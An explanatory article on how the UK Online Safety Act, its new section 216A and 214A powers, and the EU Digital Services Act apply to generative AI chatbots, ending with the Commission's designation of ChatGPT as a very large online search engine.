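# Does online safety law written for social media fit generative AI?

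## What do online safety laws regulate, and what is different about a generative model?

Online safety laws place duties on the businesses that run websites and apps, to reduce the harm people encounter there. Legislators drafted many of them with social media in mind, to address abusive posts, terrorist videos, images of child sexual abuse, and feeds that push such material to people who never looked for it. Two of the most far-reaching are the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022. The UK government introduced its bill in March 2022, and the EU institutions signed their act that October, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

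A generative service produces new content in response to a user's request. *Gen Z driving early adoption of Gen AI*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the technology as algorithms that can create text, images, video and code from a prompt. Its examples include the chatbots ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI, and the image generator Midjourney.

Most UK children now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a summary by an online safety educator, reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone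 to talk to. A Bengali report from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026), whose title translates as *Teenagers Now Rely on AI Chatbots to Make Decisions*, adds that 35% of the child users did so daily and 82% weekly, and that slightly more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried roleplay with a chatbot. It also reports that 64% of 2,081 adults in Great Britain had used one recently. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, but the other two accounts give 8 to 17, which matches the sample. All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure use rather than harm.

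### The two laws

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies mainly to search services and to user-to-user services, where users can encounter other users' content. Providers must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. User-to-user services must also swiftly take down illegal content once someone alerts them to it. For priority offences, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, providers must act without waiting for a complaint. Services that children are likely to use must also, among other duties, keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even where adults may lawfully see it. Services that publish pornography have a separate duty to check ages. The illegal content duties took effect on 17 March 2025 and the child safety duties on 25 July 2025, according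 to the government's *Online Safety Act* pages. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

Ofcom enforces the Act and writes codes of practice on how services can comply. According to the government's explainer *Online Safety Act*, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Senior managers can face criminal liability for some failures. In extreme cases Ofcom can, with a court's agreement, make payment companies, advertisers and internet providers stop working with a site.

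The Digital Services Act covers intermediaries, which are businesses that carry, store or index information supplied by others. Its duties increase in tiers. Every intermediary must publish clear terms and name a point of contact. Hosting services, which store what users give them, must also let anyone report illegal content and must explain any decision to remove something. Online platforms, which spread stored content to the public, must in most cases also run a complaints system and protect minors. The top tier consists of platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Their providers must assess systemic risks, such as risks to elections, public health or children, at least once a year, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission enforces these top-tier duties, while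 national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise smaller services. Fines can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

### Users post, services carry, other people see

User-generated content is content that one user uploads, shares or creates on a service and that other users may encounter there, such as a holiday photo on Instagram or a death threat in a forum. The company that runs the service did not write this material, which is the basis for the safe harbour, a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for other people's content, often on conditions. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. Safe harbours exist because a company that receives millions of posts a day cannot vet each one in advance and, if liable for all of them, would probably delete a lot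 of lawful speech to be safe. The Act also bars any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store.

A host's liability can depend on whether it knew about an illegal post, so a procedure called notice and takedown has developed for informing hosts. Someone finds a post and sends the host its location and a reason for thinking it illegal. The host then reviews the post and either removes it or leaves it up. The procedure handles one post at a time and cannot begin until somebody has seen the post.

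A duty of care requires a provider to assess foreseeable harm from its service and take reasonable steps against it, whether or not anyone has complained about a particular post. The Online Safety Act uses this term for its central duties. In *Online safety rules*, Ofcom describes its job as improving the systems that companies use to prevent harm, and says it does not require them to remove particular posts or accounts. A social network might partly meet such a duty by changing who can message a 13-year-old, without removing any content. The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach in its systemic-risk duties for the largest services.

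Legislators designed all of this around one sequence of events, in which a user posts something, a service carries it and other people see it. Even the broadest duties reflect this sequence. When providers assess the risk of illegal content under the Online Safety Act, they must take into account "how easily, quickly and widely content may be disseminated". When they assess risks to children, they must consider features that let adults search for other users or contact them. These are sensible measures of danger on a network, but they cover rather little of what can go wrong between one person and a chatbot.

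AI-generated material can fit the sequence. If someone makes a harmful image with a generator and posts it on a social network, the image counts as user-generated content, and Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms that the same rules apply to it as to content made by a human. In November 2024, Ofcom sent online services an open letter listing measures in its draft codes that would help protect users from the risks of generative AI, including a well-resourced moderation team, swift takedown of illegal posts, age checks and an accessible complaints process. These are measures for a platform that handles posts. The harder problem arises earlier, when the system generates the text or image.

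### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a developer has set through training. In training, software has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of answers to make useful replies more likely and dangerous ones less likely. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text, but it has no library of ready-made answers to pick from.

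Suppose a 15-year-old asks a fitness chatbot for a plan to live on 500 calories a day. The service may first run the request through an input filter, a separate program that checks for signs of danger and can block the message or redirect the user to help. If the request passes, software combines it with the earlier conversation and with standing instructions from the operator, the business that runs the service and may have licensed the model from another company. Users normally never see these instructions, which might tell the model to reply as an encouraging coach and to avoid medical advice.

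Some chatbots search the web before they answer. The system sends a query to a search engine, collects passages from the pages it finds and adds them to the rest of the model's input. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* groups chatbots that work this way, such as ChatGPT, with the AI summaries that Google shows on its results pages.

The model then computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text before it. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If c stands for the combined instructions, conversation and search results, and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of that exact answer is

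P(y₁, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The software usually chooses words partly at random, so the same question can produce answers that differ in wording and sometimes in substance. An output filter may check the answer before or while it appears on screen. Many image generators instead start from random noise and refine it in steps towards a picture that matches the request, but operators add the same kinds of instructions and filters to them.

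In this example, the teenager asked a question, and the provider's system generated the diet plan under instructions the operator wrote. The user's request plainly shapes the result, but it is unclear whether a rule made to protect carriers of other people's speech applies to such a case.

The plan is also visible only to the teenager, so no other user can report it, and a teenager who wanted it is unlikely to complain. It did not exist before the request, so nobody could have flagged it earlier, and software that compares uploads with a database of known illegal files would have found no match. A copy may remain in the teenager's chat history, but deleting it achieves little because the model will write a new plan for the next person who asks.

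Some worrying conversations contain no objectionable messages. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. Each reply may be harmless, but the child may come to rely on the chatbot instead of talking to the friends. Researchers have not yet established how often this happens or how it affects children.

However, the provider of a generative service controls more than a social network does. It can adjust the instructions, search and filters before anyone asks a question, and it can retrain the model or switch to another. Notice and takedown therefore suits these services badly, but a duty of care, which concerns design, could in principle suit them quite well. Whether an existing duty of care covers a given chatbot depends on statutory definitions that legislators wrote for search engines and services where users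 share content.

### Five test cases

Some generative services depart from the old sequence much more than others. A standalone chatbot with no web search or sharing departs from it most clearly. One person types, the model answers from its weights and the conversation so far, and no other user can see the exchange.

*A chatbot that searches the web* may look identical on screen, but it bases its answer partly on pages that other people wrote. In that respect it resembles a search engine, which both laws already cover. Unlike a traditional search engine, which mainly lists links and extracts, the chatbot composes new text from what it finds, and that text may include claims that none of the pages contain.

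With *an image generator built into a social network*, one company both makes and distributes the content. The user describes a picture, the company's model produces it, and the user can post it to the feed with a button. Until it is posted, the user may be the only person who sees it. After that, it is in the same position as any other post.

Sites where users publish chatbot characters, such as Character.AI, mix the roles of user and provider further. One user writes a character's name, personality and opening line, and other users chat with it. The description is ordinary user-generated content, but the provider's model writes the replies. When a character says something harmful, the cause may be the person who created it, the person chatting or the company that runs the model, and it is often some combination of them.

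*A downloadable open-weight model* can be used without an online service. The developer publishes the weights as a file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model on their own machine, retrain it and leave out the filters. The developer does not see what people generate and cannot recall the copies. A website that hosts the file is an ordinary intermediary and could take it down on request, but the file is a set of numbers and contains none of the text or images that people will later generate with it.

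## When does the UK Online Safety Act cover a chatbot?

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. A service that fits more than one description must meet the duties for each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*. ChatGPT is probably a search service because it can search the web. A companion chatbot (one designed to act as a friend, partner or character over many conversations) may not fit any of the three descriptions.

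### Three ways in

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service is user-to-user if content that one user generates, uploads or shares on it "may be encountered by another user, or other users, of the service". The service only needs a function that allows sharing, even if nobody has used it, and the proportion of shared content doesn't matter. A chatbot with a group-chat option that hardly anyone uses can therefore still qualify. Schedule 1 exempts some services, including internal business services, services where users can exchange only emails, text messages or one-to-one live calls, and services where users can only comment on the provider's own content.

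The Act can cover a chatbot as a search service, meaning an internet service that is, or includes, a search engine. Under section 229, a search engine must let people search more than one website or database, so a shop's chatbot that looks up answers only on the shop's own website is not a search service. Section 57 defines search results as anything the search engine presents to a user in response to a search request. The law firm Winston Taylor notes in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) that this definition is not limited to copies of other people's pages, so a summary that a model writes from those pages can count.

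It is less clear who provides the search service when a chatbot company buys its search results from another firm. Winston Taylor leaves open whether such a company controls the search function or merely uses another firm's search engine. Section 226 of the Act describes a search engine's operations as those that let users make search requests and those that "generate responses to those requests". A chatbot company supplies the box where the user types and the model that writes the answer, so it seems to control much of both kinds of operation, even if another firm maintains the index of web pages.

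Of the three routes, only the pornography route clearly treats generated material as the provider's own. Section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies to pornographic content that a provider publishes or displays, including content from an automated tool that the provider applies or makes available on the service. Section 226 provides that, for this purpose, a person who offers a tool that generates content has control over what it generates, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that its customer typed the prompt.

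But this route is narrow in other ways. It applies to pornographic images, video and audio, so a chatbot that offers sexual roleplay only in text falls outside it. It also imposes only one main duty, a highly effective age check. The provider of a standalone pornography generator that fits neither of the other descriptions does not have to assess whether the tool might produce illegal images of adults or children, although the criminal law still applies to those images.

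The Act applies to foreign companies if their service has links with the UK. Under section 4, a user-to-user or search service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is one of its target markets. A smaller service also qualifies if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe its user-generated or search content poses a material risk of significant harm to people there.

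### When software counts as a user

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has two rules for automated accounts, which social networks had long before chatbots. Under the first, content still counts as the user's if they made or posted it with "software or an automated tool applied by the user", so an AI-generated image counts as user-generated content once someone posts it. Winston Taylor points out that the user only has to apply the tool, not control it, so the rule seems to cover people who hire a chatbot from another company.

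The second rule treats a bot as a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and the service's provider does not control it. Under this rule, a stranger's spam bot that replies to posts on X is a user of X, but an assistant that X runs is not.

Section 236(7) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also provides that user-generated content keeps that status when the provider's automated tool displays it. If a user of a character site writes a racist opening line for a character, the line remains user-generated content when the site's model delivers it. The provision is harder to apply to the model's next reply, which no user wrote.

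Under these rules, the Act can cover a service without covering every piece of content on it. Instagram is clearly a user-to-user service. But Winston Taylor argues that the duties to act against content on such services apply only to user-generated content, and that the output of AI accounts run by Instagram's owner, Meta, is not user-generated. If so, Meta might have to consider the accounts in its risk assessment but have no duty under the Act to deal with anything they post.

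### How ministers and Ofcom have read the Act

The government deliberately excluded bots that providers control. In July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Baroness Finlay asked how the bill would deal with machine-generated content. The minister, Lord Parkinson, replied in a letter to all peers, *Online Safety Bill* (2023), that the bill would regulate such content on user-to-user services unless the provider controlled the bot or tool that produced it. He reasoned that providers were already liable for what they published themselves, and that the criminal law was the best way to deal with any of it that was illegal. The one exception was pornography, to which the bill only restricted access.

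That reasoning works well for a company that writes or selects what appears on its site, but less well for a chatbot company, which publishes millions of answers that none of its staff has read. Parkinson mentioned AI tools as another source of illegal material on services where users encounter each other's content, but he did not discuss a service that consists only of an AI tool.

Ofcom first explained in detail how the Act applies to chatbots in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It published the letter after users of a chatbot platform created "virtual clones" of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, two British children who had died, and after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. The letter confirmed that a service is user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's output with other users or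 talk to it together in a group chat. It also said that tools providing live internet results are search services, giving the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with results from advice websites and patient forums.

Ofcom also said in the letter that sites where users build chatbots for others to talk to are user-to-user services, and that everything these "user chatbots" produce is user-generated content. But on a site such as Character.AI, the company's own model writes the replies, and Parkinson had told peers that the bill would not regulate the output of tools the provider controls.

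The two positions are compatible if the user who applied the tool is the person who created the character, because the person chatting is then another user who encounters the result. If the person chatting applied the tool, no other user sees the reply and it falls outside the definition. Ofcom's reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since the creator chose the personality and offered it to strangers, but the letter does not set out this argument and a court might disagree.

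A year later Ofcom was still hesitant about general chatbots. *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported in November that the regulator had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described its approach as "case by case". According to Westminster Brief's *Online Safety*, one minister told MPs that "chatbots that involve live search and user-to-user engagement" were in scope, although the Act requires only one of the two. That October, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), that regulated services with chatbots had to protect users from illegal content and children from unsuitable content. His answer was accurate but did not address chatbots outside regulated services.

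In December 2025, Ofcom published an explainer saying that a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom also said that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, called on Ofcom in its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* to go further and publish dedicated guidance on chatbots under the Act.

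### The five test cases

The table applies Ofcom's reading of the definitions to the five kinds of generative service described earlier. The pornography column refers to images, video or audio.

| Service | User-to-user service? | Search service? | Pornography provider? | What the Act covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | No | No | Only if it can generate pornography | Usually nothing; otherwise age checks |
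| Chatbot that searches the web | Only if users can share output or chat in groups | Yes, if it searches more than one site or database | Only if it can generate pornography | Answers based on a search; answers from the model alone are doubtful |
| Image generator in a social network | Yes, as part of the network | Not because of the generator | Only if it can generate pornography | Images that users post; unposted images are doubtful |
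| Site for user-made characters | Yes | Only if characters can search the web | Only if it can generate pornography | Character descriptions and, on Ofcom's reading, replies |
| Downloadable open-weight model | A site where users upload it: yes. A private copy: no | No | A private copy: no | The uploaded file, but nothing that people generate offline |

A standalone chatbot is the clearest case of a service outside the Act's user-to-user rules. Winston Taylor uses the example of Replika, an app in which a user talks to an AI girlfriend. The firm compares it to a game in which players never meet, because no other user can encounter the conversation. Letting users personalise their companion does not bring the app under those rules, but letting them offer it to other users does, as on the rival service Girlfriend GPT.

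A chatbot that includes a search engine is a search service, but the Act may not cover all of its answers. ChatGPT, for example, does not search the web for every question. An answer that the model writes from its weights alone is arguably not presented by the "operation of the search engine". If so, the same chatbot could give both regulated and unregulated answers, and the user might not be able to tell them apart. Ofcom does not distinguish between the two in its letter or its explainer.

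The Act may not cover an image from the image generator until the user posts it. Under section 3, whether users have actually shared anything is irrelevant, but only for deciding what kind of service this is. Section 55 has a separate test for content, which requires that another user may encounter it. A provider could argue that an unposted image fails this test, and a regulator could answer that it passes because the user can post it to the feed with one tap.

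A site that lets users upload open-weight models is a user-to-user service, because Ofcom includes "other forms of data" in user-generated content and a model's weights are data. That alone does not make the file illegal or harmful under the Act. A developer's website that publishes the developer's own model and takes no user uploads is not a user-to-user service. A person who runs a downloaded copy at home is not providing an internet service. If a business puts the same model online for customers, whichever of the other rows fits that service applies.

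When the 15-year-old in the earlier example asks a fitness chatbot for a 500-calorie diet, the Act does not apply if the chatbot answers from its model alone. If the company adds web search, the chatbot becomes a search service and the company has duties to protect children. Adding a group chat would also bring the app under the Act, as a user-to-user service. Neither change makes the original answer more dangerous to the teenager, and a company could stay outside the Act by leaving both out.

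In March 2026, two government ministers wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) that work with Ofcom had shown that the Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services, including chatbots". They identified the unregulated services as those that draw answers only from their underlying model and have no function for sharing content. This matches the first row of the table but does not resolve the doubts about content in the rows below.

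### Section 216A: a power to bring AI services in

On 16 February 2026, after a public outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the government announced that chatbot providers would have to comply with the Act's illegal content duties, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). In a statement published as MLex's *No platform, AI chatbot will get ‘free pass’ on safety* (2026), the prime minister also promised powers to make further changes after a consultation on children. Parliament passed the resulting amendment at the end of April as section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act.

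Section 216A lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, but does not itself regulate any chatbot. The regulations can aim to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or the risk from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The second purpose matters where the output is not illegal in itself. For example, the text of a bank letter is lawful, but a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fake ones is using it to commit a priority offence.

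An "AI service" is an internet service that can, wholly or in part, generate content using AI, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. Every online service in the table meets this definition if it runs a model, including the standalone chatbot. So would a search engine with AI summaries, an online photo editor with a tool for filling in backgrounds, or a translation site. The definition doesn't cover a model that someone runs offline.

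The regulations can give these services any of the duties that user-to-user and search services have for illegal content. These include assessing risk, taking proportionate measures, letting people report content and complain, considering free expression and privacy, and keeping records. Ministers may also go beyond what the Act requires of social networks, because some existing duties apply only to content that amounts to a priority offence, while the versions for AI services could apply to all illegal content. Regulations could also require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as section 66 requires of user-to-user and search services, and to act against fraudulent advertisements, whether or not AI produced them.

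The existing duties on user-to-user services apply only to illegal content that is user-generated, so an answer that only one user sees can fall outside them. Section 216A defines "illegal AI-generated content" without that limit, so the regulations could cover a reply that the company's own model writes for one person. They may also amend any provision of the Act that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including the control rule that Parkinson described to peers.

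Ministers can give Ofcom much the same powers over AI services as it has over social networks, including powers to demand information, issue codes and guidance, charge fees and impose fines. They can also give it powers similar to its existing ones to issue notices about terrorist content and CSAM. The regulations can apply to companies abroad, provided the tests for UK links are equivalent to those in section 4. Ministers may treat different kinds of AI service differently and exempt some from particular duties.

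Regulations made under this power must serve one of the two purposes, so they cannot address harmful but lawful answers, such as most bad diet advice. They also cannot change section 234, which defines harm. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them before they take effect.

The power has been in force since the Act received Royal Assent, but ministers do not appear to have used it yet. In October, Woodhouse still described the scope of the Online Safety Act in terms of user-to-user and search services. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Secretary of State to lay a progress report before Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless ministers produce draft regulations before then. The law sets no deadline for the regulations. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published the report or any draft regulations.

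### Is the power too broad?

Hanson and Levitt wrote for the government that leaving the details to regulations would allow full consultation on new and emerging risks, and that ministers could then move quickly to deal with them. The argument about speed has some weight, since three years passed between the introduction of the Online Safety Bill and the first illegal content duties. The law firm CMS thought that ministers might be able to shape legislation within months. Seven months after Royal Assent there is no sign of draft regulations, so it is not yet clear that this route will be faster.

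Critics can object that the scope of the power in section 216A is unclear. The section does not define a chatbot, and its definition of an AI service covers a large and growing share of the internet. The regulations may also settle what "AI-generated" means. Members of Parliament voted for the power without knowing which services it would affect, and a small company with an AI tool on its website cannot tell whether it will have to carry out a full risk assessment or do nothing.

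The power also gives ministers unusual discretion. They may amend or repeal "any provision" of the Online Safety Act except section 234. Parliament must approve the regulations, but MPs and peers normally vote on them as a whole and cannot alter them as they could a bill. A future minister with a different view of online safety would have the same power.

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, made a more practical objection before the amendment appeared, in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*. He argued that the Act's rules were designed for social media and search, so chatbots would probably need their own, which would make an already complex law harder to follow. Fava agreed that legislation needed to move faster. He preferred laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them.

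The wide definition of an AI service is easier to defend than the power to rewrite the rest of the Act. Small differences in design already decide whether the Act applies, and a narrow definition of "chatbot" would probably add more differences of this kind. The section expressly lets ministers exclude photo editors and translation sites later. Adding AI services to the illegal content duties does not seem to require a power to amend or repeal almost anything else in the Act, even if that power is limited to the two purposes. Much depends on whether the government publishes a draft early enough for companies and campaigners to influence it.

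### Sexualised chatbots and section 214A

Section 216A covers illegal content for users of all ages. A separate power, section 214A, covers children's access to services, whether or not the content is illegal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which also became law at the end of April, inserted it into the Online Safety Act. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), ministers can use it to make specified internet services prevent or restrict access by children under a chosen age, to the whole service or to particular features. They could impose time limits or curfews, for example. Because ministers can specify the services, a standalone chatbot can come under these rules even if it is not a search or user-to-user service.

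The government set out how it plans to use this power in June 2026, after a consultation that drew 116,211 responses. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), announced two rules for chatbots alongside a ban on social media for under-16s. The first would bar under-18s from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. The second would let children keep using general-purpose chatbots but require users to prove they are adults to reach features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

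This would close part of the gap in the pornography rules, which do not apply to sexual roleplay in text. DSIT cited research by the Internet Watch Foundation, Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate as evidence of grooming-like behaviour on both romantic companion apps and general chatbots. More than 80% of respondents to the full consultation raised concerns about explicit content or sexual discussions. The consultation was open to anyone, so this figure does not measure how many children have had such conversations.

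The rule for companion apps is fairly easy to apply, because most of them advertise what they are for. The rule for general-purpose chatbots is harder to apply, because a chatbot may have no separate sexual feature to lock. The same chatbot that helps with algebra can write an explicit story, depending on what the user asks and what the company has trained the model to refuse. DSIT described the features it was targeting once as "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" and elsewhere as features that enable it. Under the first description, a company that never intended its chatbot for sexual conversation might have nothing to restrict. Under the second, the company would have to make the model refuse sexual requests from anyone whose age it had not checked.

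On 15 July, DSIT added to the plan a requirement that under-18s who use chatbots take regular breaks, with the length and frequency still to be decided, according to LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026). The department also promised measures against services that give dangerous, misleading or unverified mental health advice, which might include banning chatbots that pose a serious threat to children. In June, it had reported that some respondents thought chatbots could help support children's wellbeing, and said it wanted children to keep access to trusted help where this was safe.

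DSIT recorded that some organisations had asked the government to go further and strengthen the Online Safety Act with risk-based duties on chatbots. These would oblige companies to look for dangers themselves instead of waiting for ministers to restrict one feature at a time. DSIT said it would return to such concerns later. Ofcom is also still studying the subject. In November it released a discussion paper on AI companions and what they could mean for online safety, available through Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

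The government plans to use section 214A to set social media age limits before it regulates chatbots. It intends to put the age limits before Parliament by the end of 2026 and expects them to take effect in spring 2027. It has promised further regulations within 12 months of the June statement, and those for the July additions within 12 months of that announcement. Parliament may therefore not see the rules on sexualised chatbots until June 2027, or those on breaks and mental health advice until July 2027.

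## Why did the EU classify ChatGPT as a search engine?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The Commission said it did so because ChatGPT can search the web when it answers. The Act has no category for a service that writes its own content, and most of its definitions depend on information that users supply. Search was therefore the easiest way to bring a chatbot under the Act, though the Act may then cover only part of the chatbot.

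### The Act's categories

The Digital Services Act applies only to intermediary services, and Article 3 lists three kinds (Council of the European Union, 2022). A mere conduit, such as a virtual private network, carries "information provided by a recipient of the service" (that is, a user) across a network, or gives people access to one. A caching service stores such information briefly and automatically so that it reaches other users more efficiently. A hosting service, such as cloud storage, stores "information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient of the service".

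An online platform is a hosting service that makes the information it stores available to the public at the user's request, as a social network does. The public means a potentially unlimited number of people, so emails and private messages don't count. A minor feature of another service, such as the comments under a newspaper article, isn't an online platform either.

Article 3 defines an online search engine separately, as an intermediary service that lets users "input queries in order to perform searches of, in principle, all websites". Queries can be on any subject, and the results can come "in any format" that contains information related to the request.

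A chatbot is not a mere conduit or a caching service, because it doesn't pass a user's message on to other people. Hosting fits better, but only for what the user puts in. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks the service to store it, since a chatbot needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation. The chatbot's answer is much harder to describe as information the user provided. The 15-year-old in the earlier example asked for a diet plan but supplied none of it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output does not meet the definition of hosting.

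They see a stronger case for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Any registered user can find and use a custom GPT that its creator has made public, so they consider this part of ChatGPT an online platform. They don't think the same of conversations that users share by link, because these do not appear in a public directory or feed.

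The definition of a search engine suits ChatGPT better. A user's question is a query, and ChatGPT's written summary of what it finds on the web is a result in some format. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search tool, and that publishers can keep their pages out of its results much as they can with Google. The words "in principle" in the definition allow for such omissions, since even Google indexes only a fraction of the web.

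The EU's definition is still stricter than the one in the UK's Online Safety Act, which can cover a service that searches more than one website or database. A medical chatbot that looks up answers in three databases would probably be a search service in the UK but not in the EU.

### The dispute since 2023

Legal scholars began to argue about these definitions soon after ChatGPT appeared. As Lorente and Gardhouse recount, Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that the hosting definition could not cover large generative models, because the model produces the text, not the user. They cited a 2011 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, under which a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the content intervenes much more. Botero Arcila observed in the same year that even ordinary search engines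 did not fit squarely into any of the three kinds of intermediary.

Others favoured a functional reading, which gives more weight to what a service does for its users than to the technology behind it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall proposing the search engine category in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain web access. EU legislators later gave this view some support in recital 119 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage. It describes how a chatbot can serve as a search engine to the extent that it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results into a single answer.

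*Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026), published six months before the designation, argued that the Act's focus on risk required a functional reading of "search engine". It noted that the Commission had already taken a "functional approach" to the word "provider" when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. That precedent concerns a different word, and the paper acknowledged that no court had yet interpreted the definition of a search engine for generative AI.

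Lorente and Gardhouse extended the functional reading to a chatbot that does not search. They argued that a model's weights do a similar job to a search index, since both let a system answer open-ended questions from material on the web. They cited research suggesting that models retrieve many facts through fairly simple internal operations.

This argument reads the definition too broadly. Article 3 leaves the format of the results open, but it still requires searches of websites, and a model that answers from its weights doesn't search any. The Act also counts a search engine's users as people who have seen information "indexed and presented on its online interface". Even recital 119, the best support for treating chatbots as search engines, concerns a chatbot that searches the web.

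A more basic objection applies even to a chatbot that does search. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University accepts that a summary can count as a search result. But he points out that the law treats intermediaries as essentially neutral towards other people's content, whereas a generative service appears to create most of its output itself.

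The Act partly answers Bassini. Recital 18 makes neutrality a condition of protection from liability, but recital 41 treats a provider's duties separately, so a company could lose the protection and still have the duties. However, the duties apply only if the company provides an intermediary service, and Article 3 does not specify which of the three kinds of intermediary service a search engine is. A court could still decide that composing an answer is not an intermediary service, although it would then have to explain how Google's AI summaries differ from ChatGPT's answers.

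### The designation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. A year later it reported that the feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. The assessment took until the end of August, by which time the figure had risen to 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold.

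PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this figure with 364 million users for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, the only search engines designated before ChatGPT. The companies count their own users, and the Commission publishes the numbers without endorsing the method.

In its brief published reasoning, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The same day, it designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms because their users can share content publicly.

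The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the three services four months to comply, "i.e. by January 2027", so ChatGPT's new duties do not yet apply in early December 2026. It already has the general duties of a search engine. Some press reports give earlier deadlines, with Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, giving the end of November and PPC Land the end of December. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland.

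The Commission could in theory have classified ChatGPT as a platform because of its custom GPTs. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that this would have helped OpenAI, because the platform label comes with a safe harbour and would imply that the model's answers are other people's content. That risk seems smaller than the article suggests, because the Act's protection for hosts depends on who provided the information, whatever label the service has. The platform label would not have turned ChatGPT's own answers into users' content. A simpler obstacle was that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many people used custom GPTs, so the Commission had no public figure to compare with the threshold.

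### All of ChatGPT, or only search?

The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the figure of 159.1 million users covers only its search function. Before the designation, PYMNTS reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed to Euractiv that the company's published EU figures covered only search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries. If the designation covers only those answers, it could leave out the answers to about half of queries.

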